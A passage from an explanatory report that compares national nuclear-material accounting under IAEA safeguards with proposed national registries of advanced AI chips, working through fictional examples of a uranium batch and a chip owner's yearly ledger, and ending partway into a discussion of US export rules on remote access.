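# State Systems of Accounting and Control as a Model for National Compute Registries

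## How does a national system of nuclear accounts support IAEA inspection?

A state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material (national system) is the set of laws, records, reports and inspections a government uses to track the uranium, plutonium and thorium in its country. Nearly every country is required to run one. The requirement goes back to the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, check that they keep the promise. These checks, called safeguards, are meant to verify that nuclear material in peaceful use does not end up in weapons.

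An IAEA inspector at a fuel plant tests the state's declaration, its formal statement of what nuclear material it holds and where. Before the inspector arrives, the operator, meaning the company or public body that runs the plant, has logged every delivery and shipment. A government office, the national safeguards authority, has collected and checked the operator's figures and sent them to the IAEA in Vienna as part of the declaration. The IAEA describes declarations as the basis of its verification work, and it is hard to see how else it could do work on this scale. On 30 June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. In 2024 its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

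Some proposals for governing advanced AI would copy this combination of national accounts and international inspection. A compute registry would be a government record of AI chips above a set performance level, listing their owners, operators and locations. An international body could one day inspect chips to check that record. No international agreement yet requires such a registry. Whether the nuclear model would work for chips depends on the details of the nuclear accounts.

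### What the state has to do

Most safeguards agreements follow the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, a text from the early 1970s. A state that signs an agreement of this kind, called a comprehensive safeguards agreement, places all nuclear material in its peaceful activities under safeguards. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) reprints the relevant paragraphs with a commentary, and three of them define the role of the national system.

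Paragraph 7 requires the state to "establish and maintain a system of accounting for and control of all nuclear material" under the agreement. The IAEA must then verify the system's findings, including through "independent measurements and observations", while taking "due account of the technical effectiveness" of the system. Paragraph 31 also requires the IAEA to "make full use" of the national system and avoid "unnecessary duplication" of the state's work. Inspectors must therefore rely on the state's accounts but also check them independently. Much of what follows is an attempt to manage the tension between these requirements.

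Paragraph 32 deals with the accounts themselves. They rest on material balance areas. A material balance area is a zone, often a whole plant, for which the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and can establish what is inside. The IAEA compares it to a bank account, with an opening balance, deposits, withdrawals and a closing balance. For these areas the state has to provide, as appropriate:

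- a system for measuring what operators receive, produce, ship and lose, and what they have on hand
- estimates of how far those measurements may be off
- a procedure for cases where shipper and receiver disagree about a quantity
- a procedure for taking a physical inventory, which is a count and measurement of all the material actually present at a given time
- a way to evaluate build-ups of unmeasured material and unmeasured losses
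- records and reports for each area
- checks that operators follow the accounting procedures correctly
- procedures for reporting to the IAEA

Countries with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed procedures, but they still have to run a national system. Under the original version of the protocol, a state need not send an initial report or admit inspectors for routine checks, so the IAEA has little to verify. In 2024 the IAEA drew safeguards conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, and the other 15 all had the original version of the protocol.

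### One batch of uranium

The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) contains specimen forms from imaginary plants, and one form lists batch 1112583. A batch, the basic unit of the accounts, is a portion of material that the operator handles as one and describes by a single set of measurements. This batch has ten containers. One weighs 25,973 grams full and 1,504 grams empty, so it holds 24,469 grams of material. Uranium makes up 87.2 percent of that, or 21,337 grams. Of the uranium, 2.9 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium has about 0.7 percent, and weapons need far more than 2.9 percent. The whole batch contains 213,370 grams of uranium, including 6,190 grams of uranium-235.

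Suppose the batch is going to a plant that makes reactor fuel. Under the handbook's procedure, the operator tells the national authority about the delivery before the truck arrives, and the authority notifies the IAEA. When the containers arrive, the operator weighs them, compares the result with the shipper's figure, and accepts or rejects the delivery.

The operator must report the receipt at the shipper's weight, even if its own scale gives a different weight, and record the discrepancy separately as a shipper/receiver difference. If the shipper had stated 213,400 grams and the plant's scale differed by 30 grams, the plant would report 213,400 grams received and a shipper/receiver difference of 30 grams. This keeps the two plants' accounts consistent and leaves the discrepancy on record where an inspector can find it.

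The operator now enters the batch in a general ledger and in a list of every item in the plant. The authority audits the plant's receipt of the batch. The operator drafts an inventory change report, and the authority checks it, puts it into the agreed format and sends it to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month of delivery. For a delivery on 3 March, the deadline is 30 April. The IAEA adds the change to its running inventory of the state's material, and twice a year it sends the state a statement of the balance on its books for each area.

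All of this is paper. At intervals the operator has to find out whether the paper is right, and this is what the physical inventory is for. The book inventory is the last physical inventory plus everything that has come in since, minus everything that has gone out. Subtract the new physical inventory from it and the remainder is material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory

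Another specimen in the handbook, the ledger of an invented power plant named Neptune 1, shows the arithmetic over fourteen months.

| Date | Entry | Change in uranium (g) | Balance (g) | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Aug 1994 | Physical inventory | | 124,358,164 | 702 |
| 18 Mar 1995 | Shipment | −12,443,535 | 111,914,629 | 632 |
| 1 Apr 1995 | Receipt | +17,173,193 | 129,087,822 | 732 |
| 17 Jun 1995 | Shipment | −6,056,242 | 123,031,580 | 698 |
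| 24 Jul 1995 | Shipment | −12,484,496 | 110,547,084 | 628 |
| 20 Oct 1995 | Uranium consumed in the reactor | −682,078 | 109,865,006 | 628 |
| 20 Oct 1995 | Physical inventory | | 109,865,006 | 628 |

The reactor's books and physical count agree to the gram, so material unaccounted for is zero. This is normal for a reactor because its fuel comes as separate, identifiable items, and taking stock is mostly a matter of counting them. At the fuel plant, workers open the containers of batch 1112583 and process the contents. Some of the uranium goes into scrap and waste, and every weighing carries a small error, so the IAEA expects a figure other than zero there. The figure estimates how much material could have been available for diversion, but it does not show that anyone diverted any. The operator compares it with the known uncertainty of its measurements and explains it to the authority. The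 authority then has 30 days from the inventory to send the IAEA a material balance report with a list of every batch attached.

The IAEA normally gives a week's notice of a routine inspection at a plant with uranium of this enrichment. The notice is 24 hours for plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and the IAEA may make some of its routine inspections without notice. The authority passes the schedule to the operator. The day before the visit, the operator hands over an up-to-date ledger and item list, and the authority checks both. One of the authority's own inspectors joins the inspection.

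The inspector compares the state's report to the IAEA in Vienna with the plant's records, and the records with the material. Each comparison catches a different kind of falsehood or mistake. If the report lists ten containers and the ledger lists nine, somebody changed the figures between the plant and Vienna. If the ledger lists ten and there are nine on the shelf, the problem is inside the plant. If all ten are on the shelf but one holds something other than uranium enriched to 2.9 percent, only a measurement will reveal it. INFCIRC/153 therefore entitles inspectors to make their own measurements, obtain duplicate samples, check the calibration of the plant's instruments and, where the state has agreed, fix seals on containers. Inspectors can open a random sample of the containers and draw a statistical conclusion about the rest.

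Finally, the IAEA reports back to the state. Its technical conclusion for each material balance area is the amount of material unaccounted for over the period, with the limits of accuracy.

### The institutions behind the reports

In November 1973 the IAEA convened experts in Tokyo to work out what a national system must contain. The IAEA's *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material*, an article published in the following months, drew on their discussion and set out three elements to expect in any such system, however the government is organized.

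The first element is a set of regulations. They set who may hold nuclear material and how much, how accurately operators must measure it, how often they must take inventory, and when the state can suspend or revoke a license. They also provide for an information system through which the state gathers records and reports. The second element is a body that carries out the regulations. In some countries, private companies do the accounting at their own plants. In others, the state runs the plants, and the IAEA warned that it must then clearly separate the people responsible for operating a plant from those responsible for its accounts. The third element is an organization that ensures compliance, which must be governmental. For members of Euratom, the European nuclear community, a joint regional body does this work. The 2008 handbook says the authority should be independent of anyone who operates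 or promotes nuclear energy, though how separate it must be from those it oversees is a question of its own.

The United States has a working example of the information system in its Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System, a national database of nuclear material. *Interfaces between Nuclear Security and State Systems of Accounting and control* (Begley, Magleby and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the accountancy arm of the American national system. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear arsenal, manages the database. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian plants, co-sponsors it and extends it to commercial industry. The records cover inventories, movements, production, consumption and losses from the 1940s to the present.

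American operators file on standard forms that correspond closely to the reports in the IAEA's scheme. Form 741 records a transaction, Form 742 a material balance and Form 742C a physical inventory. Facilities can use free government software to check their entries for errors before submitting them. The database staff reconcile inventories of both commercial and government-owned material, and they track imports, exports and American material transferred between foreign countries.

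As a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, the United States is not required to accept safeguards and does so by voluntary agreement. It reports its facilities' imports and exports of nuclear material to the IAEA, but reports inventories and material balances only for the facilities that the IAEA selects. The database therefore serves the government's own purposes first. The agencies that pay for it also need it to manage their own stocks and to keep the promises about peaceful use that come with foreign material, which may be part of the reason it has lasted.

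### Level I and level II assurance

National systems vary widely in how closely they check operators' accounting. The article that followed the Tokyo meeting distinguished two levels of assurance. At level I, the state satisfies itself that operators are able to account for their material, and may occasionally review their performance. At level II, the state continuously verifies that their accounting has been effective. For batch 1112583, a level I authority would want to know that the plant has good scales, sound procedures and trained staff, while a level II authority would send its own people to weigh containers.

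Most systems at the time stopped at level I. Level II resembles what the IAEA has to establish, so a state that reaches it duplicates some of the agency's work, and the two need to coordinate. In return, the state could expect less inspection. The IAEA's Board of Governors had accepted that where a state continuously achieves level II, the agency could set a larger "significant quantity", the amount whose loss it must be able to detect, and could verify the physical inventory less often than the state did. The state would look for smaller losses. If it failed to keep this up, the IAEA could increase its inspection effort again, up to the level it applies in countries with level I assurance.

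The IAEA admitted that the bargain had a weakness. Nobody had calculated how much a stricter national system improves the IAEA's own conclusions, so the two sides settled the difference mainly by negotiation.

INFCIRC/153 gives the principle a legal footing. It sets ceilings on routine inspection and makes the effectiveness of the national system one criterion for how much inspection a plant receives below them. The IAEA looks at how independent the system is of the operators, how promptly reports arrive, whether they match the IAEA's own measurements, how much material is unaccounted for, and how accurately that amount is known. The ceilings depend partly on a unit called the effective kilogram, which for uranium like this is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment. Batch 1112583 counts for 213.37 × 0.029², or about 0.18. A plant that never holds or processes more than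 five effective kilograms in a year faces at most one routine inspection annually, and 27 such batches would stay under the five-kilogram limit.

The IAEA now plans its work for each state as a whole, and the technical capability of the national system is one of six factors it considers. Cooley and Moran, of the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons site, reviewed the results in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*. They found savings in Europe, where IAEA and Euratom inspectors visit plants together, share equipment and train jointly. The IAEA can also use an authority's or operator's instruments if it can authenticate and calibrate them itself. They argue that an authority's own inspection adds most when it takes place before the report goes to Vienna, because this keeps errors out of the declaration. An inspection alongside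 the IAEA's adds little assurance, though it spares the operator a second visit.

Cooley and Moran report that the IAEA had not found a way to use a national authority's inspection findings, however thorough, to reduce its own work without losing effectiveness. The obstacle is that the IAEA has to assume the authority would be complicit in any diversion its government ordered. This suggests that a strong national system makes IAEA inspections cheaper and less disruptive for the state, but does less to increase the IAEA's trust in it.

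The IAEA alone has final responsibility for detecting a diversion in time, and it cannot hand that responsibility over to a national system, however good that system is. The state remains answerable to the IAEA for its own obligations even if it has delegated the accounting to companies.

### Whom the two sides are watching

The Tokyo group also stated that a national system is aimed at anyone under the state's authority, whether a plant operator, an individual or a group, who diverts nuclear material to "unauthorized uses". A technician who steals uranium from batch 1112583 has no authorization, and neither does a company that secretly sells it abroad. But a government that orders the plant to set material aside for a bomb has, at least in its own view, authorized the act. The national system was not designed to catch that kind of diversion, but IAEA safeguards were. Their stated objective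 is the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities to weapons or to purposes unknown, and the state itself must account to the IAEA.

IAEA texts do not always distinguish the two purposes. The 2008 handbook at one point gives safeguards and the national system the same objective. A few pages later it separates a national objective, to account for material and help detect losses or unauthorized removal, from an international one, to provide the basis on which the IAEA can work. The second passage is closer to the Tokyo statement and to how the system operates, since the state and the IAEA use the same records to check for wrongdoing by different parties.

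A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Comparing the report, records and containers is a good test of correctness but a poor test of completeness, because an unrecorded store of uranium produces no discrepancy in the accounts of the declared material. In February 1992 the Board of Governors affirmed that the IAEA has the right and the obligation to verify both, but its means of doing so were limited. In routine inspections under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, inspectors may examine only the records and go only to strategic points agreed in advance.

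The remedy was the additional protocol, a further agreement that widens what a state must declare and where IAEA inspectors may go. The Board approved the model text in May 1997, and by mid-2025 144 states had one in force. It covers fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, uranium mines, the manufacture of certain equipment, and plans for the future. Much of this information is not recorded in a plant's material accounts. An education ministry may know about university research, and a ministry of natural resources about the mines. The IAEA therefore advises each national authority to set up legally enforceable channels to the rest of its government to obtain the information it must declare.

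## What would a national compute registry record?

The basic unit in nuclear accounts is the batch, and much of the material has to be weighed before it can be reported. A compute registry could use the individual chip as its unit, since an AI chip leaves the factory with a serial number and remains one chip until it is destroyed. Registering chips would therefore be more like the bookkeeping at the Neptune 1 reactor, where staff counted fuel items and the books balanced to the gram, than like accounting at a fuel plant, where every weighing introduces a small error.

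*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are in a building only if they have a record of which chips should be there. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, mostly lacks such a record. Its license applications and export filings show the total that sellers have shipped to a customer, which can differ a good deal from what the customer has in its racks today.

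### Who reports, and to whom

The idea of a compute registry goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed that an international group of governments run a directory of who owns each advanced AI chip. Governments would check how companies train large AI models by examining activity logs on a random sample of the companies' chips, and they would need a complete list to draw that sample from. Tracking would start at the factories. Each firm that handled a chip on its way to the buyer would be responsible if it went missing, and the final owner would report any resale or damage.

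In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) instead made governments responsible for reporting. Under the hypothetical treaty in an appendix, each state would notify an international organization of the advanced AI chips on its territory, including their locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers, and keep this information up to date. It would also declare the machines that make such chips. Data center chips would be allowed only in factories, data centers, storage and disposal sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. This is much closer to a nuclear declaration than Shavit's directory is, because the state is responsible for the contents.

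Later proposals differ mainly over whose reports to rely on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) proposes that chip producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to an international registry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that a minimal version could begin with reports from six companies: the chip designer NVIDIA, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Those six could report how most AI chips are produced and where a large share of them end up, but they would know much less about the rest of the market. According to Avellar and Grunewald, NVIDIA's chips also reach buyers through server builders, a handful of large distributors, and a diffuse network of small resellers worldwide.

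Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a registry in which chip owners and data center operators would register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator. Each sale would require an update. They also consider a registry of data centers, perhaps all those that draw more than a megawatt, to cover buildings that have no AI chips yet but could house them later. They would focus more on chips than on buildings, because only a small fraction of the world's data centers hold AI chips and advances in training methods may let several distant sites work together on training.

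The most demanding proposal is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would halt work toward AI that far exceeds human ability. Under Article V, governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites and submit a register of these clusters to an international body. (The H100 is an NVIDIA data center chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, the connections between them and, where available, their serial numbers. Governments would have to update it at least every 90 days, and nobody could transfer chips without 14 days' notice and the international body's approval. A government could hardly comply without a national registry, but the article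 does not specify how to collect the data from private owners.

A national registry would ideally collect reports from both chip sellers and data center operators, because each has information the other lacks. A seller knows who bought a chip but not where it is two years later, while an operator knows what is in the building but has no special knowledge of what else the owner bought. Nuclear material accounts record both the shipper's and the receiver's weights for the same reason.

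Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of an ownership and location registry as "High" and expect it to take less than a year to build. They have low confidence in most of their ratings, and they assume governments as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the rating covers technical feasibility and presupposes political will. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Chip registries, which Ansari compares to nuclear material accountancy, are at the second level, "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research.

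In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found a chip location registry in seven. The eighth, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), may not be a real exception, because its registry would store "usage location" along with ownership and transfers.

### One chip's entry

The specimen below combines fields from several of these proposals. Tarn Data, its sites and the T-80 chip are fictional.

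| Field | Entry | Who supplies it | Who can contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip model | T-80 | Chip seller | Importer |
| Serial number | T80-0047113 | Chip seller | Importer, inspector |
| Performance | 16,000 TPP | Chip seller | Registry authority, from the published specification |
| Arrival in the country | 3 March | Importer | Customs |
| Owner | Tarn Data | Owner | Chip seller |
| Operator | Tarn Data | Data center operator | Owner |
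| Site | Colne, hall 2, rack 31 | Data center operator | Owner, inspector |
| Last change | Installation, 12 March | Whoever made the change | The other party to it |

Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of computing power in American export rules. The registry authority, the national body that keeps the registry, needs a chip's TPP to decide whether the chip belongs in the registry. It can also add up the TPP of many chips. Ten thousand T-80s, for example, have a combined TPP of 160 million, and a rule for large data centers could apply above a total like that.

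Tarn Data owns its chips and runs the buildings they are in. In colocation, a customer rents space and power and installs its own hardware, so the owner and operator are different companies, and the operator may know little about the machines in the customer's locked racks. The form therefore has separate lines for owner and operator, and the owner must tell the operator or the authority which chips it has installed.

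Some proposals would add fields. The draft treaty would record the connections between chips, because a large training run needs many chips that can exchange data quickly. The same 1,000 chips are therefore more useful to a developer in one fast cluster than as scattered machines. Al Ramiah and colleagues would log each chip's declared end use. That seems a poor fit for this kind of entry, because a cloud company may rent the same chip to several customers in a week and the field would soon be out of date. Scher and Thiergart treat where chips are and what they are doing as separate things to verify, which is probably better.

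### What has to trigger a report

An entry is only as good as its last update. At least these events would have to lead to one:

- Import. The importer files the serial numbers and the name of the first recipient. In the scheme of Al Ramiah and colleagues, customs officers compare the shipment with the registry and seize hardware that is not in it.
- Sale. Seller and buyer both report, so that a sale with only one report stands out.
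- Installation. The data center operator adds the site and the date. Until then the chip is in a warehouse, and remote methods for checking a chip's location do not work on a chip without power.
- Move. The sending site reports the departure and the receiving site reports the arrival.
- Repair exchange. The operator reports one serial number out and another in, and the repair firm takes the faulty chip onto its own account.
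- Loss, theft or destruction. The owner reports it. Shavit would have the authorities investigate if one owner lost a large number of chips, in case the owner was lying to escape oversight.

A country that makes its own AI chips would add production at the top of the list.

If an owner can remove a chip from the registry by calling it broken, a false repair report is the easiest way to remove a working one. The draft treaty closes this loophole by counting every defective or surplus chip as working until the international body has certified its destruction. It also bans the resale of salvaged parts without permission.

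### A year at two sites

Tarn Data begins the year with 10,000 chips, 6,000 at Ashby and 4,000 at Colne. In March it receives 800 more. In June it moves 64 servers, each with eight chips, from Ashby to Colne. It also replaces chips that fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, Tarn would replace about 48 chips during the year.

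| Date | Event | Ashby | Colne | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Opening count | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| 12 March | Receipt of 800 chips | 6,000 | 4,800 | 10,800 |
| 20 June | Move of 512 chips | 5,488 | 5,312 | 10,800 |
| All year | Repair exchanges: 48 out, 48 in | 5,488 | 5,312 | 10,800 |
| 31 December | Balance in the registry | 5,488 | 5,312 | 10,800 |
| 31 December | Physical count | 5,488 | 5,304 | 10,792 |
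| | Difference | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The exchanges don't change the totals, but they replace 48 serial numbers. An agency with only delivery records would see deliveries of 10,000 chips, 800 chips and 48 replacements, and would count 10,848 chips at Tarn.

The difference at Tarn should be zero because chips are counted, not weighed like the material at a fuel plant, where measurement error can explain a small difference. The staff scanned every chip, so the authority knows which eight are missing. All eight serial numbers belong to one server, and the last change in each entry is the move of 20 June.

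The authority asks for the paperwork. Ashby's dispatch log lists 64 servers, and the carrier's records show that the driver collected 64 and delivered 63. Colne's receiving log also lists 63, but the clerk who confirmed the arrival in the registry had copied Ashby's dispatch list without checking the receiving log. According to the carrier's file, the loaders dropped a server and the driver took it to the manufacturer's repair depot, which never reported this to the registry.

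An inspector goes to the depot and finds the server on a shelf. She reads the eight serial numbers and switches the chips on. Six respond, and she verifies their identity electronically. The other two are dead, so she can identify them only by their labels. The depot files its missing report, and the authority moves the eight entries from Colne's account to the depot's.

Under the nuclear rule for deliveries, the receiver checks the shipper's figure for itself. That rule would have exposed the error in June. If the registry had required Colne to scan the chips on arrival, it would have shown 512 sent and 504 received. The other eight would have stayed on Ashby's account as "in transit", and the registry could have sent an alert after a time limit.

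If someone had sold the server instead of dropping it, the records would have looked the same until the inspector reached the depot. The inspector could not have told an accident from a theft by the count alone, but the count narrowed the inquiry to one server, one day and three companies.

Tarn scanned everything. The authority would more likely check a sample, as IAEA inspectors do with containers of uranium. If it had asked to see 300 of the 5,312 chips listed at Colne, the chance of picking at least one of the missing eight would have been about 37 percent. If 53 chips had been missing, 1 percent of the site, the chance would have been about 95 percent. Sampling is therefore poor at finding clerical errors but good at finding large diversions, which is its purpose in the proposals. Baker's treaty focuses on "many" chips at undeclared locations, and Belfield argues that random audits would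 probably be enough, since training a leading AI model takes a great many chips. An inspector who works from the list can find missing chips, but to find surplus ones she has to pick chips from the racks and look them up in the list.

To reduce inspectors' travel, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A chip smuggled to another country is unlikely to arrive in time. They argue that the burden on owners would be small, because data centers already swap out faulty chips and BIS could lend a replacement from a reserve stock. A national authority could run the same test by having owners ship chips to its own office.

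A cruder check, proposed by Scher and Thiergart, is to compare the power a site draws with the power its registered chips should need. Each chip needs about one kilowatt, so Tarn's missing eight-chip server would change the total by only eight kilowatts at a site that uses more than 5,000. The method might reveal that a whole hall of servers was missing, though a mixture of old and new machines would make even that harder to detect.

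### How often to report

Tarn's ledger combines event reports with a yearly count. Either one alone would have left a gap.

If Tarn had sent the authority only a full list every six months, the interval that BIS sets for foreign data centers in one of its programs, the 48 exchanges would have appeared as missing chips and unfamiliar new ones, with no explanation for either. A chip could also have left on 2 January and returned by the end of June without the lists showing its absence.

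A registry based on event reports alone would contain only what people remembered or chose to report. The eight chips from the dropped server would have stayed recorded at Colne indefinitely, but a physical count exposed the error. A periodic list has the same weakness if the operator prints it from its own database without checking the racks.

The nuclear system uses both kinds of report, and so does the draft treaty, with its 90-day register and notice of transfers. A company like Tarn would have little reporting to do. Its one receipt, one move and 48 exchanges come to about one event a week, and reporting the exchanges monthly would bring the total to 14 reports a year.

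Prior approval is much more burdensome. The draft treaty makes no exception for ordinary repairs, so 48 times a year Tarn might have to wait two weeks before sending a faulty chip to the depot. A reserve of approved spare chips would ease this, as would a rule allowing small repairs to be reported afterwards. Advance notice makes more sense for Tarn's June move, because an inspector could have watched the loading.

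### Uranium and chips as things to register

Chips are easier to register than uranium in one respect, because they have none of the losses to scrap and waste that occur in a fuel plant, but most of the other differences make them harder to register.

An inspector who doubts the label on a container of uranium can measure the contents, but looking at the outside of a server does much less to establish its identity. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved replacing missing equipment with non-working replica servers that had the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers.

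Avellar and Grunewald propose treating the serial number as a first screening. The inspector then has a powered-on chip prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it. This should stop someone from faking a chip's identity with a sticker, but it is less clear whether it would stop a government. Scher and Thiergart note that some current chips have such keys, but that outsiders don't know how well the keys would withstand a well-funded state with physical access to the chip. They estimate that a sound system of chip identities would take one to three years to develop. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel et al., 2024) lists hard-to-fake identifiers among the field's unsolved problems.

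The number of chips is another concern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Proponents reply that this is a tiny part of the chip industry. Belfield, drawing on earlier work with Sastry and others, puts the most advanced AI chips at less than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. Few plants can make them, either. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen in 2023 that could make chips with features fine enough for efficient AI training, and Sastry and colleagues think it would be very hard to build a secret plant anywhere near the leading edge. This is a strong answer for new chips. A database with 20 million entries is also not unusual, but keeping the entries accurate is more work. If chips everywhere failed at the same rate as at that supercomputing center, owners would make about 90,000 repair exchanges a year.

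Chips that are already in use pose a harder problem. A state that joins the nuclear system starts by reporting all its material, and a compute registry would need an equivalent. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them, but it identified the sites of only 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the rest and would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues would look for them with mandatory reporting, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Belfield argues that the problem shrinks with time, because chips fall behind within a few years and a hidden stock soon loses its value at the leading edge. Uranium, by contrast, stays usable. Belfield's argument is convincing for a company that has to compete with the best models, but less so for a government that would be content with an older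 one. The first national inventory is likely to be the weakest part of any registry.

Most of the owners are private companies, and some of the buyers are individuals. Shavit points out that data center operators buy most of these chips, which are expensive and need a lot of power and cooling, and that these companies can easily track their hardware. The few individual buyers could be exempt. Sastry and colleagues would limit tracking to types or quantities of chips where personal privacy is less at stake, and the draft treaty leaves out holdings below 16 H100s. Owners could exploit an exemption by splitting their purchases, so the treaty forbids them to combine exempt chips or rotate them among sites to avoid monitoring, and requires governments to make reasonable efforts to watch for such clusters. If a T-80 is about as powerful as an H100, Tarn's 48 faulty chips, from one company's repairs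 in one year, would be enough for three clusters at the treaty's limit.

Owners can also resell chips, and a missing chip is hard to find because it emits no radiation and looks like any other computer part from a distance. Shavit and Belfield both rely on the chain of custody, which makes the last recorded holder responsible for a chip and so gives that holder a reason to report a sale and be careful about the buyer. This rule works while the holder is within reach of the law. Once a chip crosses a border, enforcement depends on the other country's registry or its willingness to help. Avellar and Grunewald concede that some re-exporters and foreign governments may not cooperate with an American registry.

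Uranium has to be in the reactor that uses it, but somebody on another continent can rent Tarn's chips at Colne and train a model on them without moving any hardware or changing any field in the registry entry. The proponents accept this limitation. Scher and Thiergart treat the location of chips as a necessary first step toward checking their use. They also see an advantage in the separation, since a country could gather its chips in a few places that are easy to inspect while people everywhere used them through the cloud. Belfield would have governments supplement the registry by collecting and sharing limited information about large cloud computing jobs, information that only the cloud company renting out the chips could supply.

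## What do chip owners and cloud operators already have to report?

A cloud company can report on large computing jobs only if it can see them, and the companies involved in a data center see different things. In the simplest case, one company owns the building and the chips and signs the customer contracts, but these roles are often divided among separate companies. BIS allowed for this in January 2025, when it split its approval program for foreign data centers in two. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that one party may own the building while others guard it, own the chips, run the computer security or use the computing power.

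### Three views of the same chips

A cloud provider that owns its chips knows the most. It can list them by model and serial number from its purchases. Its software assigns chips to customers, so it also knows how many each account is using and for how long. It has a name and a means of payment for every account, though it may have to investigate to find out who owns the customer. It knows least about what customers use the chips for. It can see, for example, that 800 chips ran close to full power for six weeks while exchanging large amounts of data, which suggests that someone was training a large model. To learn what the model was for, it would have to read the customer's files or ask the customer.

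A colocation landlord knows who its tenant is and how much power the tenant draws, but has no need to count the chips in the racks. Power draw is a poor guide to the number of chips, because a hall that draws 800 kilowatts may hold 800 AI chips or only ordinary servers. If the tenant rents its machines out, the landlord has no contract with the people who use them. A law firm's briefing on Mondaq (2026) says that colocation landlords may have assumed American export controls were not their concern. It warns that they could be liable for restricted chips in their buildings, and suggests they find out which chips they host, who owns and uses them, and for what. Landlords would have to rely on what the tenant tells them for most of this, unless the lease lets them open the racks.

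A reseller rents capacity from a cloud provider and rents it out again. It knows how many chips it rents, but probably not their serial numbers and possibly not which building they are in. It knows its own customers, but if some of them are resellers too, it may not know who they rent to. Because it doesn't run the machines, it often knows even less than the provider about how they are used.

Suppose Tarn Data, the invented company from the previous section, rents its 800 new chips to Bexley Compute, an invented reseller that divides them among 20 AI companies. Tarn can report all 800 serial numbers but only one customer, while Bexley can report its 20 customers but no serial numbers. The registry authority needs both reports to connect the chips to the companies using them, and if Bexley is in another country, the authority may get only Tarn's.

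### The American rule of November 2026

Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS took the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that American export controls did not cover supplying computing capacity. BIS reasoned that the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. After BIS tightened its rules in October 2023, a Chinese company could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips through a third country, but it apparently could rent time on them there.

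The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this practice. BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the public can still comment, until 19 January 2027.

Anyone who exports or re-exports a controlled chip or server, or transfers it within a foreign country, now needs a license if they know it is going to a data center that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

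Aggregate TPP is the sum of the ratings of all the chips. The rating of one chip is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps it can perform each second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can perform 494.75 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers:

2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

Crossing the threshold therefore takes 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). It takes 334 of NVIDIA's newer B200s, which are rated at about 36,000 TPP each. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era framework that BIS never enforced and has formally withdrawn, would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice the new threshold. The new threshold is still about 47 times the 16 H100s at which the draft treaty on superintelligence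 would start to register clusters.

### Applying the threshold

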